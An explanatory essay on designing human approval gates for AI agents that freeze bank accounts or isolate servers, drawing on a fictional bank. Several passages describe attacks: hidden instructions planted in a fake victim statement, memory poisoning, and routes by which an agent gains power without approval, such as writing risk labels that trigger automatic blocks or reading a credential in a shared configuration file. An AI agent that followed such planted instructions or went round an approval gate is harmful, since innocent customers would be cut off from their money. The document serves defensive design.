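# Human approval gates for AI agents that freeze accounts, block customers or contain systems

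## What an approval gate is and what it is for

An approval gate is a point in a software system where an action proposed by an AI agent waits until someone with the right authority allows or refuses it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software. Each request it makes to another program is a tool call, which consists of the name of an action and its parameters. A call to freeze an account, for example, specifies the account and the reason. Most tool calls in a bank's fraud team or a company's security team only fetch data, and a mistaken one wastes a little time. Approval gates are for the few calls that hurt someone when they are wrong, because they cut a person off from their money or stop a machine that other people depend on.

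At Larkfield, a fictional bank, three transfers totalling £4,800 arrive within an hour on a Thursday afternoon. The account belongs to a customer who earns £1,900 a month and spends most of it. One of the senders has just told her own bank that a swindler talked her into paying. Larkfield's fraud agent checks the account's history, finds a login from a new phone that morning, and classifies the account as a probable mule account, one that receives stolen money and passes it on. It proposes a freeze. The agent may well be right, but the customer may instead have sold a motorbike to a stranger who paid with somebody else's money, and a freeze could keep him from the wages due on Friday.

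A freeze stops all or most use of an account until someone lifts it. The agent could have proposed a smaller action, such as a temporary hold or a block. A temporary hold is a short, reversible stop on a payment or an account. It ends by itself unless someone extends it, whereas a forgotten freeze stays in place. A block refuses one payment or shuts one user out of a service, without affecting anything else.

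### The five stages

An approval gate lets an agent propose a freeze but not carry it out. The agent can read transactions, argue a case and send a tool call naming the freeze, the account and the grounds, but it has no credentials to freeze anything. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, describes this as separating an agent's ability to initiate an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it. Permanently blocking a bank account is first on its list of actions that should wait for approval. Banks have long applied the same idea to their own staff through maker-checker, where one employee prepares a transaction and another authorises it.

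The gate is a program between the agent and the bank's account system. When the agent tries to freeze an account, the gate holds the request, stores it and notifies an approver. It does not assess whether the freeze is justified. The people who configured the gate have more power than they may realise, because they decided in advance that freezes must wait, for how long, and what happens if nobody answers.

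A fraud analyst with authority over the request decides whether to allow or refuse it. In some systems she can also narrow it before allowing it, for instance from a freeze to a hold. She doesn't need the technical means to carry out the request, and it is better if she doesn't have them.

If the analyst approves the freeze, a separate service executes it. Only this service has credentials for the account system, and it has no discretion. It should carry out only the freeze that the analyst saw. This requires parameter binding, a technique that makes an approval valid only for the exact action, target and values she approved.

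The last stage is a record of what the agent proposed and why, who decided and when, and what then happened to the account. The gate and the executing service write it, auditors read it, and the agent should not be able to change it. Builders skimp on this stage most often. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects and found no trail of security events in 40% of them, structured records of actions, actors and times in 20%, and logs built to expose tampering in another 5%. These figures are rough, because a single author classified the projects with the help of AI agents and the projects are mostly general-purpose tools. Still, a bank that builds on ordinary agent software shouldn't assume that it comes with a usable record.

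### The same gate in a security operations centre

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. Suppose an agent working for one at a manufacturer sees the server that takes customers' orders contacting an address known for malware, and proposes to isolate the server from the network. Isolation is a form of containment, a security action that limits how far an intruder can reach. Disabling a user's account is another. *Beyond Zero* (2026), which describes a security architecture for large companies, defines containment as removing some or all of a user's or agent's access in response to a perceived risk. Some containments end when the user passes a check. Others are rather like a bank freeze, because they end only when the security team lifts them, perhaps after interviewing the user and a manager.

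As at Larkfield, the agent proposes isolating a machine, an analyst decides whether to do it, and the software that controls the company's machines carries it out. Recent research designs put the gate in roughly the same place. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), quarantining an email inbox goes ahead automatically once a second agent has checked the reasoning, but disconnecting a computer cannot proceed until a human analyst clicks the approval button. *SENTINEL-RL* classes disconnecting a computer as irreversible. Reconnecting the machine does not recover the orders lost while it was offline. *AgentSOC* (2026) sorts whole response plans instead of single actions, sending those with a high projected impact on the business to analysts and running the others automatically.

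### Two ways of being wrong

An approver can err by acting wrongly or by failing to act. If the Larkfield analyst allows the freeze and the motorbike was real, she has acted wrongly, and the customer cannot reach his wages on Friday and misses his rent. If she refuses and he was a mule, she has failed to act. By evening the £4,800 has left the country and the woman who reported the swindle has lost her savings. The bank bears part of the loss in either case through complaints, refunds or fines, but the loss falls first on someone outside the bank, either the customer or the woman. At the manufacturer, a wrong isolation stops the order system and a missed intrusion spreads to the next machine, and both losses fall mainly on the firm that employs the approver. That probably makes the security analyst's choice easier to weigh honestly than the bank analyst's.

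Cases of acting wrongly were well documented before AI agents. In 2022 US regulators fined Bank of America a combined $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards for unemployment benefits during the pandemic. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's announcement, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the bank's defective fraud-detection program locked accounts automatically, and customers who had done nothing wrong found it hard to get the decision reversed. The regulator expected the bank to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in redress on top of the fines. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) concerns cardholders who had themselves reported transfers they hadn't authorised. It faults the bank for finding that no error had occurred and freezing accounts "based solely on" an automated filter. Some of these people may have suffered both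 errors, losing money to theft and then losing access to their accounts.

In September 2025, shop owners, street vendors and other workers in Thailand found their accounts frozen without warning, and queues formed at cash machines, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). A central bank official explained in The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday to ease account freeze* (2025) that the police and the banks had widened their tracing of money from mule accounts, so the freezes also caught accounts further along the trail that had received the money. A vendor could be caught this way by selling noodles to a mule. The authorities had a decent reason for tracing so widely, since they were trying to recover money for scam victims, according to The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025). They accepted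 more wrongful freezes in order to miss less of the scam money. Investigators and bankers ran this campaign and it still froze the accounts of thousands of innocent people, which is a reason not to expect too much from human involvement alone.

An approval gate can prevent a wrong freeze, because a person can refuse it, but it can only add to failures to act. The approver can wrongly refuse a justified freeze, and stolen money can move while the request waits in a queue. The gate also doesn't help with a mule account that the agent never noticed, because no request reaches the approver. A bank that measures only how many bad freezes its gate stopped therefore leaves out the failures to act that the gate added.

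### What a gate adds to rules, monitoring and review

The simplest alternative is a fixed rule that forbids an action. Larkfield might decide that its agent can never close an account, whatever the evidence. Such a rule takes none of a reviewer's attention and isn't affected by fatigue, but it also means that nobody asks about the motorbike. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses fixed rules and human approval in sequence: rules that deny actions apply first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and a person decides whatever neither set covers. (The paper calls the whole sequence an "Approval Gate"; here the term means only the step where an action waits for a person's decision.) *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run a company's servers, also combines the two. Its table of permissions lets an agent read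 freely on live systems, requires approval for changes, and forbids deletion.

Monitoring means that a person watches the agent work and can stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used public information to study 30 widely used agents and found that 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, while 5 offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Unlike a gate, which holds an action until someone approves it, monitoring lets the action go ahead unless someone intervenes. That may be enough for an agent that spends an hour drafting a report, but an account freeze takes effect almost instantly, so a watcher will usually learn of it only after it has happened.

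Review after the agent has acted is meant to repair the damage. A reviewer can lift a freeze and, by looking across many cases, can find that the agent keeps mistaking market traders for money mules, which no single approval would reveal. How much this helps the customer depends on how quickly it happens. *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (The Nation, 2025) reports that, after the September complaints, Thai banks promised to release innocent people's accounts within four hours to one working day, down from three to seven days, and to suspend only the sum linked to the fraud. A week-long freeze can mean missed wages for a stallholder's staff, whereas a four-hour one is an annoyance. The narrower suspension probably helps as much as the faster review, because customers can still use the rest of their money in the meantime.

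### How agent software pauses

Vendors of agent software now offer a standard feature for pausing a program in the middle of a task and resuming it hours later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes how this works. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of executing the call, then returns a list of interruptions and a saved state of the run. The developer's own application approves or rejects each item and resumes the same run from the saved state. If the review takes a day, the application stores the state and loads it later.

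This cycle does not require a human. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to decide, and its sample code loops through the interruptions and approves every one. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but it means a bank can install the whole mechanism and see requests pause and resume in its logs without a person reviewing them. OpenAI also warns that some of its automatic checks run only at the start or end of a chain of agents, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the effect. For Larkfield, that means validating at the freeze itself, because a check on the agent's opening instructions would miss a freeze that a second agent proposes halfway through.

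*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends a pattern for separate reviewers that comes closer to the bank's division of powers. The workflow issues a token, which works like a numbered claim ticket, and stops. The token goes to an approval application, which shows the reviewer the decision and then returns the token with a message of success or failure. The application, not the reviewer, holds the credentials. AWS also has lighter options. One shows the user the function name and parameter values for a yes or no, and another passes the entire call to the surrounding application, which can validate, change or reject it. These options suit a shopping assistant, where the person using the agent is normally also the approver, but they are wrong for a freeze, which needs a separate approver.

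Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers much longer waits. One function can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running. Another is for agents that write code to call their tools. The software records the pending action and its arguments, then stops before the tool runs. On approval, it goes through the same code again, but reuses the results of completed steps instead of repeating those steps. Otherwise, approving the freeze might send the customer a second text message or open a second case file.

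Cloudflare's examples also leave much of the recording stage to the bank. The sample approval screen always gives the approver's name as "admin", so if a bank copied it, the log would not show who made each decision. The sample audit table accepts only "approved" or "rejected" as a decision, so it has no value for a request that timed out. AWS asks for a fuller record that includes the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision and any escalation.

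Requests that time out need more careful treatment than they get on these pages. When no reviewer responds, AWS suggests escalating or falling back to something safe, "typically blocking the operation"; Cloudflare suggests escalating or rejecting automatically; and OpenAI, writing about cybersecurity actions, tells developers to fail closed, meaning that the action doesn't run. That is clearly the cautious choice for deleting a database, but it may not be for freezing an account. If Larkfield's analyst has gone home and the request lapses, the account stays open and the money leaves, which is the second kind of error. *UPA* lets each organisation choose whether to end the request or keep holding it. One solution would be to hold outgoing payments temporarily while the freeze awaits a decision, though a hold is also an action against a customer and can also be wrong.

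### How common approval gates are

The best count so far is in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), which covers 21 agent systems in production, using public documentation as of April 2026. Fifteen of them (71%) could pause for approval while running. Of the five kinds of human involvement in security that the paper distinguishes, this approval is the only one that stops the agent to wait for a person. Sixteen systems limited what an agent could access, and 14 had written policies.

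The figure of 15 appears in the text and the summary tables, but the appendix table that lists the approval mechanisms individually seems to name only 13 products, which would make it 62%. More importantly, the figure counts systems that have a gate, and several of these also let the user switch it off. Wang and colleagues list modes that skip every approval, and "always allow" buttons that users press to escape approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when people face many requests, most of them harmless. The sample consists of coding tools, agents that operate a computer, and general business platforms, and includes no bank fraud systems.

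The survey by Staufer and colleagues, whose information runs to the end of 2025, is less reassuring about business platforms, the products in either survey closest to what Larkfield would buy. Among its 30 agents, 3 command-line tools asked for confirmation before sensitive operations, and 4 browser agents did so only for high-risk steps such as payments. Six business platforms often ran with no human involvement during a task once an event such as a new email triggered them. In HubSpot's Breeze, which the survey examined closely, approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically, as a fraud agent does when an alert comes in, can work in the background without it.

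## Separating the authority to investigate from the authority to act

An agent can freeze accounts in the background only if someone has given it the credentials. A bank that withholds them doesn't have to rely on a vendor's default settings, because the agent can then only propose a freeze. Bankers and computer scientists developed this separation of powers long before AI agents existed, mainly to guard against dishonest staff and faulty programs, and some of their reasons apply to agents better than others.

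### Where the principle comes from

Maker-checker is the two-person rule banks use for transactions. It is a form of segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person or system can complete it alone. The basic rule sets no standard for how carefully the checker must review a transaction, so a checker who signs without reading still complies.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for software that controls access to information. Separation of privilege is the closest to maker-checker. Under this principle, a protection mechanism should, where feasible, require two keys, which different programs, organisations or people can hold. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only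 when two people give the correct command.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles also apply here. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of powers the job needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access for authority, and that designers should be suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier check. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access. Like an approval gate, it gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review but may be fine.

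David Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), were more concerned with keeping a company's records correct than with keeping them secret. In their model, users can change important data only by running certified programs, and the system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data. The list must respect the separation of duties. Whoever certifies a program, or changes the list of who may use it, must not be able to run it. Each program must log enough to reconstruct what it did, and must either turn untrusted input into valid data or reject it.

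At Larkfield, the account's status would be the protected data, the freeze procedure would be the certified program, and the agent's proposal would be untrusted input. Unlike maker-checker, the model also requires that an engineer who decides which agents may request freezes be unable to carry one out.

Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it failed Clark and Wilson's rules, even though it enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duty. They also gave a commercial example of dynamic separation of duty, where a person's permissions depend on both her job title and what she has already done with that transaction. Under such a policy, an analyst can propose one freeze and approve a colleague's, but can never approve her own. Approval gates need the dynamic version because few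 fraud teams can afford staff who only check other people's work.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, asks for less. Its *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) updated its principles for managing the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems. The update covered information technology and change management, and followed a 2014 review that found several of the principles poorly implemented. Principle 9 deals with controls. The Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*, says that a sound programme of internal control requires "appropriate segregation of duties". This doesn't demand a second person for every transaction, and a bank could satisfy it while letting an agent place small holds alone.

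### What a second decision is worth

The usual argument for a checker is that she catches errors. Suppose Larkfield's agent proposes 1,000 freezes, 50 of them are wrong, and the analyst misses 20% of the wrong ones. Ten wrongful freezes then go through, or 1% of all proposals. A second analyst who also misses 20%, independently of the first, would reduce that to two, or 0.2%.

The multiplication is valid only if the 20% holds for the particular errors that this agent makes. If the analyst only rereads the agent's own file, it probably doesn't. The agent never looked for a motorbike sale, so the file doesn't mention one, and an analyst who reads it with great care will find three suspicious transfers and a new phone. Let *s* be the share of wrong proposals whose error she cannot see from the file. She misses all of those and 20% of the rest, so the share of proposals that become wrongful freezes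 is

5% × (*s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)).

When *s* is zero, this gives the original 1%. When half of the errors are invisible, it gives 3%. When all of them are, it gives 5%, the same as Larkfield would get with no analyst.

Under the formula, Larkfield gains more in this example from giving the analyst a new source of evidence than from training her to read more closely. When half of the errors are invisible, training her to miss only 10% of the visible ones lowers the figure from 3% to 2.75%. Having her phone the customer lowers it to 2% if the calls make half of the invisible errors visible, even if she still misses a fifth of the errors she could now see. The true value of *s* is hard to know, because a bank learns it only by finding out later which of its freezes were wrong.

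This calculation covers only wrongful freezes, but the analyst will also refuse some justified ones. If she refuses 4% of the 950 correct proposals, 38 mules will keep their accounts, along with the 40 innocent customers her review protects. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the 1% figure doesn't measure.

### Bias, deception and responsibility

Another argument for the separation is that whoever built a case is poorly placed to doubt it. A human investigator who has spent three days on a file may want to have been right. An agent has no reputation to protect, but its earlier conclusions can still influence what it looks for. Once Larkfield's agent has classified the account as a probable mule, it works from that classification, and its later searches may turn up more suspicious transfers and no bill of sale.

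The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives some support to this worry. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. For AI systems generally, it recommends that people who took no part in designing a system monitor it after deployment, to keep the monitoring objective. But none of this requires the fresh look to come from a person. Larkfield could start a new run of the agent without the earlier conclusion and ask it for the best innocent explanation of the same transfers. That would take little effort and is probably worth doing.

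The risk that someone will deceive the agent is a better reason to withhold credentials. A fraud agent reads text written by strangers, such as customers' messages and uploaded documents. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts malicious instructions into such text to change how the model behaves. Someone who wants a rival's shop shut for the weekend could send Larkfield a fake victim statement with hidden instructions to freeze the shop's account. If the agent had the power to freeze accounts, the document could trigger a freeze without anybody at the bank making a decision, whereas an agent without that power could at most file a bad proposal.

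Part of this protection holds even when the approver is tired or careless. An agent under an attacker's influence cannot pay out money or delete an account, because it has no credentials for either and no way to request them. The protection is weaker for the freeze itself, because the fake statement is now in the analyst's file and may fool her too. The separation does not help when the hidden text leads the agent to drop a case, which is what a mule would want. The FSB also describes memory poisoning, in which attackers plant false data in the knowledge store an agent consults. This could distort many proposals over a long period, each plausible on its own.

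The remaining argument is that a named person must answer for the harm. According to the FSB, institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even where machines do most of the active monitoring. A named approver gives the frozen customer, and the bank's own managers, someone who can be asked why. (What the bank owes that customer in law is a subject for a later section.)

Accountability of this kind means little unless the approver could really have decided otherwise. An analyst with forty seconds per case and a manager who dislikes refusals has little real choice and is mostly there to take the blame. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the FSB's draft, comes with a working paper by the company's founder, Malka Sprung, that sets out what a reviewer needs for her decision to count as independent. The system must have verified her identity, and she must hold delegated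 authority, receive the relevant evidence, follow an applicable process and leave a record that others can review. Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent in this area, and she claims no results comparing her design with others, but her conditions are sensible.

These arguments support different parts of the design. The danger of deception is a reason to keep credentials away from the agent, whoever does the checking. Errors and bias are reasons for a second check based on different evidence, which another program could partly provide. A person is strictly required only because someone must answer for the harm.

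### How to build the separation

Larkfield would start by giving the agent its own identity, with credentials that can read transactions, login records and past cases but cannot change them. The FSB's suggested practices include individual identifiers for agents and least privilege for agents and any sub-agents they start. If the agent instead ran under an analyst's login because that login already has access to every system it needs, it would also inherit the analyst's other permissions, perhaps including approval. The log would then record the agent's actions under the analyst's name.

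Read-only access still carries risks. An agent that can read every customer's records can also leak them, and the FSB suggests watching for agents that query databases they don't need or read more customer records than the task requires. In a mule case, a sensible limit would be to let the agent read only the records of the suspected account and the accounts that have exchanged money with it. Developers should also check each "read" tool for side effects. For example, an investigation tool that asks the customer for documents can alert a mule that the bank is watching.

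The agent's only output should go to an interface that accepts proposals. To request a freeze, the agent would submit an account number, an action from a fixed list, the grounds, and references to the supporting records. The interface checks that the account exists and that the action is on the list, following Clark and Wilson's rule for untrusted input. It then stores the request as pending and returns a reference number. It should have no general-purpose command that runs whatever code the agent writes, because such a command would allow actions that nobody thought to list. The interface should also be small because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, nobody notices unwanted access paths in normal use. People have to find them by inspecting the software line by line, which they can only do if there isn't much of it.

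If the agent sends references to records instead of pasted excerpts, the approver's screen can fetch the transactions from the bank's own database. A misled agent could still leave out a payment that would explain the activity, but it couldn't misquote the payments it includes.

When an approval arrives, the separate service that executes freezes checks that the approver has authority over the account and that the request is the one she saw. It makes these checks at the moment of execution, as complete mediation requires, because an analyst who had authority when she logged in in the morning may have moved to another team by the afternoon. The service's password must also be stored where the agent can't read it. If the agent could read a copy in a shared configuration file, it could freeze accounts without approval.

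A ban on self-approval has to cover cases where the proposer and approver have different names. If the agent starts sub-agents with their own identifiers, the gate has to treat the agent and its sub-agents as one party. An analyst who suspects an account could also tell the agent to build a case for freezing it and then approve the proposal, which would make her both maker and checker. The gate should therefore record who started each investigation and bar that person from approving its result. In fraud work, an automatic alert will often start the agent, and in those cases this rule excludes nobody.

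Neither the agent nor the approver should be able to edit the list of approvers. The FSB describes a training scenario from the 2026 library of the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a British public-private body. In it, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a financial institution's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses those accounts to steal data and commit fraud. Anyone who can create staff accounts may also be able to create one with approval rights.

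The manufacturer's security team would use a similar setup. Its agent would read logs through an account that cannot send commands to any machine, and a separate service would have permission to isolate the order server. If one product both collects logs and isolates machines, a single credential may allow both, and the team would need to replace it with separate credentials before connecting the agent.

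### How the separation leaks

Even after a bank builds all of this, the agent may still decide in practice whose account to freeze. The most likely cause is the case file. Suppose it opens with "probable mule account", lists the three transfers and the new phone, and recommends a freeze. The analyst has no other source of evidence and twenty more cases in her queue, so she approves, as she would almost anything in that format. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes this worse. GOLDAi describes the general problem as institutional authority migrating into a model's behaviour without anyone having decided that it should.

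The FSB suggests investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without modification. But when the agent is usually right, careful reviewers can also approve many proposals in a row. If 5% of proposals are wrong, an analyst who catches 80% of the errors and refuses nothing else will approve 96% of what she sees. Over 50 proposals, she has about a 13% chance of approving every one, so a bank that disciplined everyone with 50 straight approvals would punish some careful people. Over 100 proposals, the chance falls below 2%. A run that long is better evidence of careless review, though the agent may also have made fewer errors than usual during that period.

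An agent that can close alerts also has some authority to act, because closing an alert settles the case just as a freeze would. If the agent decides that the £4,800 came from the sale of a motorbike and dismisses the alert, no approver sees the case. If the agent is wrong, the money leaves. Likewise, a security agent that wrongly dismisses the alert about the order server leaves an intruder in place. Larkfield could send a sample of closed alerts to its analysts, which would at least show how often the agent makes this mistake.

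An agent can also gain the power to act through other software. Larkfield might let its otherwise read-only agent write a risk label on the customer's record. If the payment system automatically stops transfers from accounts with a high-risk label, the agent can impose something close to a freeze without human approval. Bank of America's trouble with unemployment benefit cards was similar in one respect, since an automated filter's output was enough to freeze an account. Before connecting an agent, builders should check which other programs act on each field the agent can write.

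People who approve a general rule may not see the many individual decisions that follow from it. GOLDAi cites a case study from the FSB's report in which an agent proposes fraud detection rules and the bank's fraud team approves each one before use. GOLDAi presents this as a good example of separating proposal from effect, and it is one for the rules themselves. But if an approved rule then blocks payments automatically, it may stop thousands of customers whom no approver considered. How far the team has approved those blocks depends on how well it could foresee them, for instance by first running the rule on last month's payments.

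Finally, an attacker may impersonate the checker, and separating the two roles gives no protection if the same attacker controls both. The FSB warns that criminals can use AI-generated voice and video to pose as staff who have authority to approve high-value transactions.

### Objections from delay, context, cost and automated checking

The most serious practical objection to this separation is delay, since stolen money can move while a freeze waits for approval. Separation doesn't slow the investigation, and a well-prepared case shortens the decision, but some waiting remains. Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendation to refuse access by default doesn't simply carry over to freezes. They made it partly because people quickly notice and fix a wrongful refusal, but nobody notices a wrongly refused freeze until the money has gone. The best reply is probably to let the agent place a temporary hold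 by itself while the freeze waits for approval. That gives up some of the separation for speed, and it is defensible only if the hold is short and small.

Another complaint is that the analyst checking the agent's work lacks context. The agent may have read hundreds of records, while she gets a page. The FSB recommends documenting an agent's key intermediate steps, including the data and tools it used, and an analyst who can open that documentation has more of the context. She still shouldn't retrace the whole investigation, because it would take too long and she could miss the same evidence the agent missed. She should instead look for one or two facts that would show the agent to be wrong. In the motorbike case, that might be a message from the buyer.

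In the same example, if each of the 1,000 proposals takes ten minutes to check, the analysts spend about 167 hours and prevent 40 wrongful freezes, or a little over four hours per freeze prevented. If half of the errors can't be detected from the file, they prevent only 20, and the time per freeze prevented doubles to more than eight hours. Spending four hours of an analyst's time to keep an innocent customer's wages available seems worthwhile to an outsider, though a bank that bears little of the customer's loss may disagree. The same effort would not be justified for an action that does almost no harm, and the FSB likewise wants controls in proportion to the importance and risk of each use.

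The checker could also be a model. *SENTINEL-RL*, the research design from the previous section, already lets a second agent clear the quarantine of an inbox. If the second agent is the same model reading the same file, its errors will tend to coincide with the maker's, and the result moves back towards 5%. A hidden instruction may well work on both copies. A different model with access to different records should do better, but the bank would still need to know which model each product runs on. The FSB notes that suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice, so products from two vendors could end up running on the same one.

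GOLDAi raises a different objection to machine checkers, which would hold even if their errors were independent. When one AI system monitors another, the bank learns something about how the monitored system behaves, but this doesn't establish who authorised the action. GOLDAi instead proposes a governed layer of rules and policies that determines whether an action may proceed and refers some cases to people. It argues that people are more effective at designing those rules and handling referrals than at reviewing every output in real time. That could well be right for routine cases, but it is less convincing for mule accounts, where the innocent explanation is often a fact that nobody wrote a rule about.

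A reasonable compromise is to have the second model review proposals before the analyst sees them. It can attach doubts to a proposal or return it to the first agent for more evidence, but it cannot approve a freeze or silently discard a proposal. If it could silently discard good proposals, more mules would be missed without any approver knowing.

### What supervisors and banks say in 2026

The FSB report, published in June 2026 as a draft for comment, is the fullest international statement on the question. It offers a non-binding menu of practices. For agents in general, it suggests defining which actions are prohibited and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people originally set. For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds, it also suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value,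 limits on direct access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out the payment, and an audit trail. The report also describes as a misconception the idea that human involvement guarantees effective oversight.

The transaction controls fit payments better than freezes. A freeze moves no money, so a threshold based on value might never apply to it, even though a freeze can harm a poor customer more than a large mistaken payment harms a rich one. A bank that wants a human to approve freezes should therefore classify every freeze as a high-risk action.

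National supervisors have mostly given more general guidance. The FSB cites publications from authorities in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada as examples of a shared emphasis on strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management, especially where the stakes are high. These aims are reasonable but too general for a fraud team to use in deciding which credentials its agent may hold.

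Each US bank has to work out for itself where a fraud agent's authority ends. According to Sprung's paper for GOLDAi, the three federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. Under the same footnote, a bank's broader risk management should determine the controls for such systems. The agencies planned to ask for public input but had not done so by mid-July. Sprung adds that a bank's other duties still apply to its use of agents.

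Early products for banks seem to leave decisions to people. Sprung describes a financial-crime agent that the banking software supplier FIS and the AI company Anthropic are developing with two banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank. Amalgamated said that human investigators would keep authority over decisions, including whether to file a suspicious activity report, which notifies the authorities of possible crime. These announcements about a pilot don't show how often the investigators will disagree with the agent.

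Banks have been much stricter with the outside agents that customers use to manage their money. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, which relays reports published on 22 October 2026, describes restrictions at several large US banks. Morgan Stanley has blocked these agents from its platforms. Citi doesn't let them log in to customer accounts or transact directly on its digital banking platforms, but allows limited read-only access through approved providers. JPMorgan and Bank of America were also imposing restrictions, and Charles Schwab was blocking unauthorised agents, though its chief executive said there weren't many. The reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses, so the banks appear to be responding mostly to the risk of them.

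These restrictions don't show how the same banks limit their own fraud agents, but the reasoning is similar. Many banks are willing to let an agent read balances but not move money. They also object to customers handing over their passwords, because the bank then struggles to tell the agent from the account holder. Larkfield would create the same problem by running its agent under an analyst's login. According to IBTimes UK, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to make sure that a human authorises money leaving an account. With a customer's own agent, that human is normally the customer, who has a strong reason to check because the money is hers. A bank employee approves a fraud agent's freeze, but a mistaken freeze harms the customer, who may be unable to pay the rent.

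## Deciding which actions wait for a person

An agent without credentials has to request every action, but a person doesn't have to review them all. The gate can pass some requests straight to the executing service, under a rule that the bank approved in advance, and hold the others for an analyst. The bank should decide which requests to hold before the agent starts work, because an analyst in the middle of a suspected theft case is badly placed to think about policy.

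### Sorting the actions

The sorting starts with a list of actions, each paired with a kind of target. "Isolate a computer" is too broad, because isolating a salesman's laptop interrupts his work for an afternoon, while isolating the manufacturer's order server stops the company's sales. Larkfield would likewise list a freeze on a personal account separately from a freeze on an account used to pay other people's wages. It can then rate each pair on reversibility, harm if wrong, number of people affected and harm from delay.

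An action is reversible if undoing it puts the affected person back roughly where they were. Lifting a two-hour hold usually does this. Lifting a week-long freeze restores access to the account, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. Some actions have no technical undo. Microsoft lets security teams reverse most automatic clean-up actions in Defender, its security software, but not commands that an analyst runs through a remote session called Live Response. An undo can also fail. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an unsigned blog post, relays a warning from Microsoft's documentation that a laptop sending all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted connection to the office network, loses contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated. A team should test releasing such a laptop before it classes isolation as reversible.

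"Harm if wrong" means the harm a mistaken action would do to the people it affects on a bad but plausible day, such as the day before payday. The number of people affected includes everyone who depends on the target, so freezing a small firm's account may affect sixty employees as well as the owner.

The harm from delay is the share of the loss that happens while a request waits. It depends on how fast approvers actually answer, day and night. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, recommends tracking the age of approvals, which Larkfield would need to estimate this harm.

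The ratings lead to one of four classes:

| Class | When it applies | Bank example | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Little harm if wrong, one person affected, easy to undo | Decline one card payment and text the customer | Quarantine a malicious file |
| Temporary hold, then review | Real harm if wrong, costly delay, and a short reversible version exists | Hold outgoing transfers from a suspected mule account | Isolate a laptop for a few hours |
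| One approver | Real harm if wrong, and delay costs little | Freeze a personal account that is already on hold | Disable an employee's account after working hours |
| Two approvers | No real undo, or many people affected | Freeze a company's payroll account | Isolate the order server |

If an action that needs two approvers is also urgent, the gate should place a hold until both approvers respond, provided a harmless enough hold exists. Some actions fit no row in the table because they are harmful and urgent and have no smaller version. For those, the bank has to compare the harm of acting immediately with the harm of waiting.

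Huang and Zhou sort actions by reversibility and impact alone. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions and that very fine ones are a burden to maintain, which is a good reason to stop at four classes. Their worked examples also show why the harm from delay needs its own rating. In their design for a telecoms network, with five minutes per alert, the agent fixes low-priority faults by itself and escalates serious ones. In their design for an emergency department, with sixty seconds per patient, the agent only recommends, probably because a triage nurse is already there and asking her adds almost no delay. These are designs, not trials, but the same reasoning applies to a fraud team with an analyst on duty.

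*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, gives a longer list of factors, including how critical the machine is, how far the attack has progressed and how recoverable the damage is. NIST also advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive, and approval requests should not be handled that way either.

The gate, not the agent, should look up each request's class, based on the action and the target. If the agent could mark its own requests as urgent, instructions hidden in a customer's document could cause it to mark them that way.

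### What waiting costs and what it saves

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's suspicion is right, *L* the loss that an immediate freeze would avert, and *C* the harm of a wrong freeze. Then an automatic freeze is worth, on average,

*pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

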